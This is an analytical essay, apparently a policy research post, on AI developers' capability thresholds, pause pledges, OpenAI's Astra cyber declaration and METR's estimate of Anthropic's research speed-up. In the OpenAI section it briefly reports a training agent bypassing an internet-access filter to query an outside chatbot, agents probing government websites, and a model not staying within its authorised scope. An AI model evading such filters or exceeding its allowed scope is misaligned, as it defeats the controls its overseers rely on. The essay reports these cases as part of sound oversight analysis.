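Testing more often helps most, because the six-month interval is the largest part of the delay. But even instant tests and an instant pause would raise the line only to about 13 hours, a third of the threshold, because the buffer must also allow for sudden jumps and for abilities that the tests miss.

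A wider buffer causes more false alarms. Suppose the developer sets the line at 4.1 hours to be safe, capability then doubles only every eight months without a jump, and the tests are accurate. The model would cross the line about 26 months before it reaches the threshold. A developer that pauses at the line would stop work on a harmless model for up to two years while its competitors continue.

How much a false alarm disrupts development depends on what the developer has prepared. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model set off a warning and the next level of protections was ready, the company only had to switch them on before continuing. If they weren't ready, it would pause and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If it had been, and the model posed no risk close to the next level, Anthropic could write new tests and resume. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but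 the company that loses money during the pause also decides whether the alarm was false. METR's template avoids this conflict of interest by having an outside organisation review the case.

Testing more often can make the tests worse, as Anthropic found with its three-month interval. In the example, shortening the interval from six months to three lets the developer raise the warning line by a factor of 1.56. If the rushed tests understate the model's capabilities by 1.56 times as much as the slower ones did, the developer has gained nothing.

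A common approach is to test in two stages, running quick automated tests often and thorough ones only when the quick ones show a change. Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all used some version of this. Two-stage testing stops saving work when models pass nearly all of the quick tests, as Anthropic's now do in biology, because every model then needs the thorough tests.

Testing during training addresses the 12-day problem, in which a large run crosses the buffer before testers finish. But a half-trained model hasn't yet had the fine-tuning that brings out many of its abilities. Anthropic warned in 2023 that such a model's performance may not grow in proportion to compute, and relied on the buffer to allow for this. Fully fine-tuning a copy at each checkpoint could solve the problem, but it takes time and compute from the main run. Anthropic considered doing this for higher levels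 of danger.

A developer can also train in smaller steps near a threshold. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could limit further training of a model just below a threshold to less than the usual fourfold increase until protections were ready. Halving the step brings the tests closer together without changing the rest of the schedule.

**A faster response** depends partly on preparation. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. By 2025 it aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. The slowest part may be the argument over an ambiguous result, and training continues during that argument unless a rule stops it. METR's template has such a rule. If the developer can't confirm that its security matches the model's abilities within four weeks of starting the tests, it halts frontier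 development until it can.

The rule will also sometimes make a developer pause over a model that turns out to be safe. If other developers don't pause too, only that developer is set back, and this was one of the considerations behind Anthropic's largest change to its policy.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A buffer is only useful if crossing the warning line triggers a response. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to protect them. It kept the core of that commitment through version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would delay training equally capable models until its security was good enough and, in extreme cases, delete a model's weights.

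Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this with two lists. One contains the protections Anthropic plans to put in place whatever its competitors do. The other contains what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
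- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protections are as good.

Whether Anthropic would pause used to depend on what a model could do and which protections were ready, but now it also depends on competitors. To judge whether it has a lead, Anthropic has to forecast when other companies will match its model, even though it can't test what they are building. It expects to lack enough information in many cases and to have to use its judgment. If a competitor catches up, the delay may also end before the protections are ready.

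Neither promise covers a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon. For that danger, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, but it has not promised to stop if they prove inadequate.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses influence and the chance to do safety research on the best models. It admitted that this had not happened yet. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous for that, and US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

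Anthropic's last reason was that a single company might not be able to meet the highest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

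The argument from ambiguity is the weakest of these. Companies need a buffer because they can be uncertain whether a model has passed a threshold, and Anthropic's earlier policy required it to treat a model as over the threshold if it couldn't show otherwise. Anthropic activated stronger safeguards under that policy in May 2025 and described the burden as reasonable. Ambiguous results make it hard to persuade other companies, but a company can still act on its own warning line.

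The argument about competitors is stronger, but it applies equally to every company. If each company waits for evidence that the others are being careful, none pauses, even if all would prefer a general pause. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors helps only if those competitors go first.

The 2023 policy also provided for reckless competitors by letting Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe, after consulting governments and making its case in public. Anthropic needed strong evidence to keep going under that exception, whereas version 3.0 obliges it to stop only if there is strong evidence for doing so.

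The feasibility argument is harder to answer. If the required security is impossible for one company, promising to pause until it is in place means stopping indefinitely while others continue. A company might well abandon such a promise, and it is more honest to say so beforehand. But this supports changing the promise only for the most dangerous levels of capability, because Anthropic had already met the safeguards for the level below.

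Anthropic has since softened the change. In April 2026 it added that it might also pause in other situations, and it described that month's changes as mostly clarifications. Its July version says that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. No test result or forecast obliges it to pause in those other situations, so these statements are not pause triggers, however carefully it chooses its warning lines.

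## Checking the method against thresholds crossed in 2026

In 2026, two developers each announced that they had reached a capability threshold in their own policies. OpenAI declared on 1 September that its Astra model was Critical in cybersecurity, and Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Both companies had some notice, but they differed in how sure they wanted to be before acting and in how much work they stopped.

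### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI's policy has two levels of cyber ability, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a High model removes obstacles that now limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in under seven months.

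| Date (2026) | What OpenAI decided | What was already running |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution | The model was finished and launched that day |
| 7 August | It said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet stronger controls | Staff were working with Astra |
| 18 August | It announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release | Training of its latest models; its largest planned run was on hold |
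| 28 August | It let the largest run go ahead | |
| 1 September | It declared Astra Critical and limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers | Preparations for release |
| 3 September | It began releasing Astra to selected customers | |

OpenAI described the August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Reuters covered the first statement in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

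The August decision was a detection trigger, since it followed a few days of internal tests on an existing model. OpenAI's policy calls for robust safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so those safeguards should have been ready before the training that gave Astra its ability. By that standard the trigger was late, even though OpenAI acted before it had proof.

Public trend forecasts would not have helped, because AISI's February trend projected that models would reach eight-hour cyber tasks in August 2027. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded that trend by May, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that revised its forecast after each of these events would have had about three months' notice from the first and 18 days' from the second.

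The High level might have served as an early warning for Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High six months before it first doubted that Astra was below Critical, and it tests each new frontier model, so it had time to run several rounds of tests and prepare. However, a precautionary High label gives little indication of how close a model is to Critical, since each stronger model that followed would presumably also have been High. To see how quickly its models were approaching Critical, OpenAI would have needed several intermediate thresholds or a score that kept rising.

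OpenAI's standard of proof let it pause work 25 days before it declared the threshold crossed. A company that waited for a firm finding would have kept working during those weeks. The pauses were partial, since internal work that met the stronger controls could continue, and the largest run resumed before the Critical declaration. Two days after the declaration, customers began to receive a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's policy allows such a release if the safeguards are good enough, so the threshold delayed some work by weeks and changed the conditions of release.

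OpenAI's widest halt came later and for a different reason. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On either account, a model's behaviour caused the halt, rather than a capability forecast or test score. Days after the pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

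### What Anthropic's threshold measures

Most capability thresholds concern what one model can do. Anthropic's threshold for AI research also covers how fast its models are improving, which a test of one model can't measure. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

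- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. The doubling has to hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

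At twice the normal rate, one year brings two years of normal progress. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, so a year at twice the rate multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

The words "observe or expect" allow a forecast to trigger the threshold, which is useful because a change of pace takes time to show up in scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index of capabilities normally rises by 15 points a year, and that individual models land up to 3 points above or below the trend. If the pace doubles, a model released one month later is only 1.25 points above the old trend, which could easily be chance. After six months the gap is 7.5 points, and the change is clear. By then the company has made a year's progress in half a year, and the research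 behind those models was done even earlier.

But the definition of "expect" doesn't include a date by which the doubling must arrive or a probability the company must assign to it. On a literal reading, a company that expects AI to double the pace of research some time in the 2030s would meet the threshold today, while another could wait until it was sure its next model would do so. A forecast trigger for a training run avoids this problem because it covers a fixed period.

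It is also unclear whether the threshold marks the danger itself or a point before it. METR calls it an early warning threshold, which makes sense if the main danger is AI that can do all the research by itself. But Anthropic has no lower threshold for the acceleration itself at which it must act. Anthropic wrote in the policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding protections.

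### How close Anthropic was by July

METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's public reports on these risks. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR agreed but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR recommended reporting more leading indicators, which are measures that change before benchmark scores do.

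Anthropic included leading indicators in its second risk report, published on 14 August and covering February to July. It kept the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests had saturated, as the blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The assessment therefore relied more on the leading indicators. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two.

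The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

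In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

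How a company should respond to such a finding depends on its standard of proof. If Anthropic had to believe it more likely than not that the threshold was crossed, it was right to hold off in August. Under the standard OpenAI used for Astra a week earlier, Anthropic would have declared the threshold met, since it could hardly rule out something it had called plausible. Anthropic's own policy used a similar standard until February.

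### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside check so far on a developer's pace of AI R&D. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and analysing internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

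The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on interviews and redacted data, METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

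Unreleased models contributed a good deal to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that METR saw only under codenames. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October. In its system card (the safety report released with a new model) for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it added data from newer models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. An outside body that had to call a pause from public scores would therefore have had less evidence than the company, and later.

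The estimate also depends on how METR did the analysis, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which could exaggerate the change, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

If the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, Anthropic's ninefold illustration shows how much these differences matter:

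| Speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Growth in effective compute in a year | Time for a fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the normal pace | 9 times | 7.6 months |
| 1.4 | METR, models from all developers | 22 times | 5.4 months |
| 1.9 | METR, Anthropic's models | 65 times | 4.0 months |
| 2 | Anthropic's threshold | 81 times | 3.8 months |
| 2.8 | the top of METR's interval | 470 times | 2.7 months |

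These rates also affect Anthropic's other thresholds. Effective compute triples in six months at the normal pace and grows ninefold at twice that pace, which is more than the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy. A developer whose research speeds up has to test more often for weapons and cyber abilities too, or lower the warning thresholds for them.

The 1.9 figure may overstate the speed-up for two reasons. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR allowed that it may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also said that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI made much difference. If an earlier period was 10 percent faster than METR's baseline, the speed-up would be about 1.7. However, METR noted that progress could accelerate further as Anthropic automates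 more of its research.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and stressed that this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and AI's share has grown since. Staff told METR that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions are still rare but may soon matter more.

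The most striking numbers come from informal polls and are the least reliable. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. If each researcher really did 12 times as much useful work but progress was only twice as fast, something else would be holding the company back.

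METR looked for such limits and found no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project. The dispute over Anthropic's second condition is about whether the rate has doubled, and the exact share hardly matters. The condition only requires that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and 80 percent leaves a wide margin for error.

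Outsiders can't settle that dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. The redacted material includes forecasts of how future models will score, which are needed for a judgement based on expectation. Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

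Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended that decision. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. His argument is reasonable for Anthropic's methods but less convincing for a forecast score, which would give competitors little information about how a company will reach it.

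Ajeya Cotra of METR drew a firmer conclusion than her colleagues' report. She wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Mowshowitz, who quotes her, was also largely unsurprised by the report, but noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These forecasts were too low, as experts' forecasts had been for mathematics and virology.

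Naam makes the sceptics' best argument, that scores on checkable tasks overstate progress on real research. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so Naam and METR could both be right. Anthropic's models might be improving twice as fast on problems with checkable answers and much more slowly at deciding which experiments to run. The "aggregate capabilities" in Anthropic's policy could mean either skill, but deciding which experiments to run matters more for whether AI can keep accelerating its own development. Still, the tests suit the first part of the threshold as Anthropic has been measuring it, and they don't depend on asking staff how productive they feel.

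### The three versions of the prospectus

Anthropic made its declaration in its prospectus, a document for investors that describes a company's business and the risks to it. A company must file one if it plans to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed three versions in just over two weeks, and Zinner compared them.

On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It gave as grounds its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not its observations of current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

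The admission of 2 November matters for detection triggers because Anthropic recognised a change of pace only afterwards, even though it has its own test scores, its unreleased models and the people who trained them. The delay arose because, as Anthropic wrote in the final filing, much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. Only a forecast can avoid that delay, and the declaration did come before some of the evidence. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the system card concerns a single model and the declaration concerns where the company's research is heading.

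Anthropic did not explain which future models it had in mind, how large an acceleration it expected or when it would come, so readers can't check later whether the forecast was right. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. On 5 November, McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on the pace of progress and on where Anthropic stood relative to its policy.

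### Late, early or without consequence

Whether Anthropic's trigger fired in time depends on which danger it was meant to catch. If the danger is the acceleration itself, the declaration was probably late, because it came 118 days after the date by which METR thought a crossing plausible and 88 days after Anthropic published the August report. In those 88 days, Anthropic finished training at least one more of the codenamed models, and effective compute grew about 2.7-fold, assuming METR's rate of 1.9 and the ninefold illustration.

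If the danger is AI that can do all of Anthropic's research, the declaration was early. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's internal figures on automation and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. On that estimate, the acceleration threshold gives about 13 months of warning. Mowshowitz thinks the time may be shorter, since a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Either period would be long enough for a company to finish its tests and stop work, if it had committed to stop.

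Anthropic has made no such commitment for this case. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the steps Anthropic planned to have taken by the time it reached the threshold, including making its models harder to steal and recording everything that happens in its AI development. The policy also lists ambitious security research, regular checks on whether models have dangerous goals, and tests in which Anthropic's own staff outperform outside bug bounty hunters at breaking its safeguards. These measures could reduce the risk considerably, but none requires Anthropic to halt work.

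Anthropic dropped its pledge but kept part of it, a promise to delay that depends on strong evidence that competitors are either behind or careful. Anthropic is unlikely to have that evidence. OpenAI, for example, says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic's commercial plans also work against a pause. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that the first version of the prospectus describes "closing the loop", in which AI builds better AI, as central to the business, and that Anthropic warns it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic's safety policy treats the same event as a danger. Chief executive Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down in September, but Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, beyond letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

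One consequence of crossing the threshold doesn't depend on rivals' cooperation. Anthropic intended the threshold to match its definition of "highly capable" models, and its policy calls for at least one independent outside expert to review its risk reports on the protections it plans for them. METR's work shows that such a review can change what a company tells the public. The Associated Press report *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, published by KSL, quoted METR's finding that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Five days after METR published that finding, Anthropic declared the threshold met. However, METR could not stop any work, and Anthropic decided which parts of the evidence the public could see.
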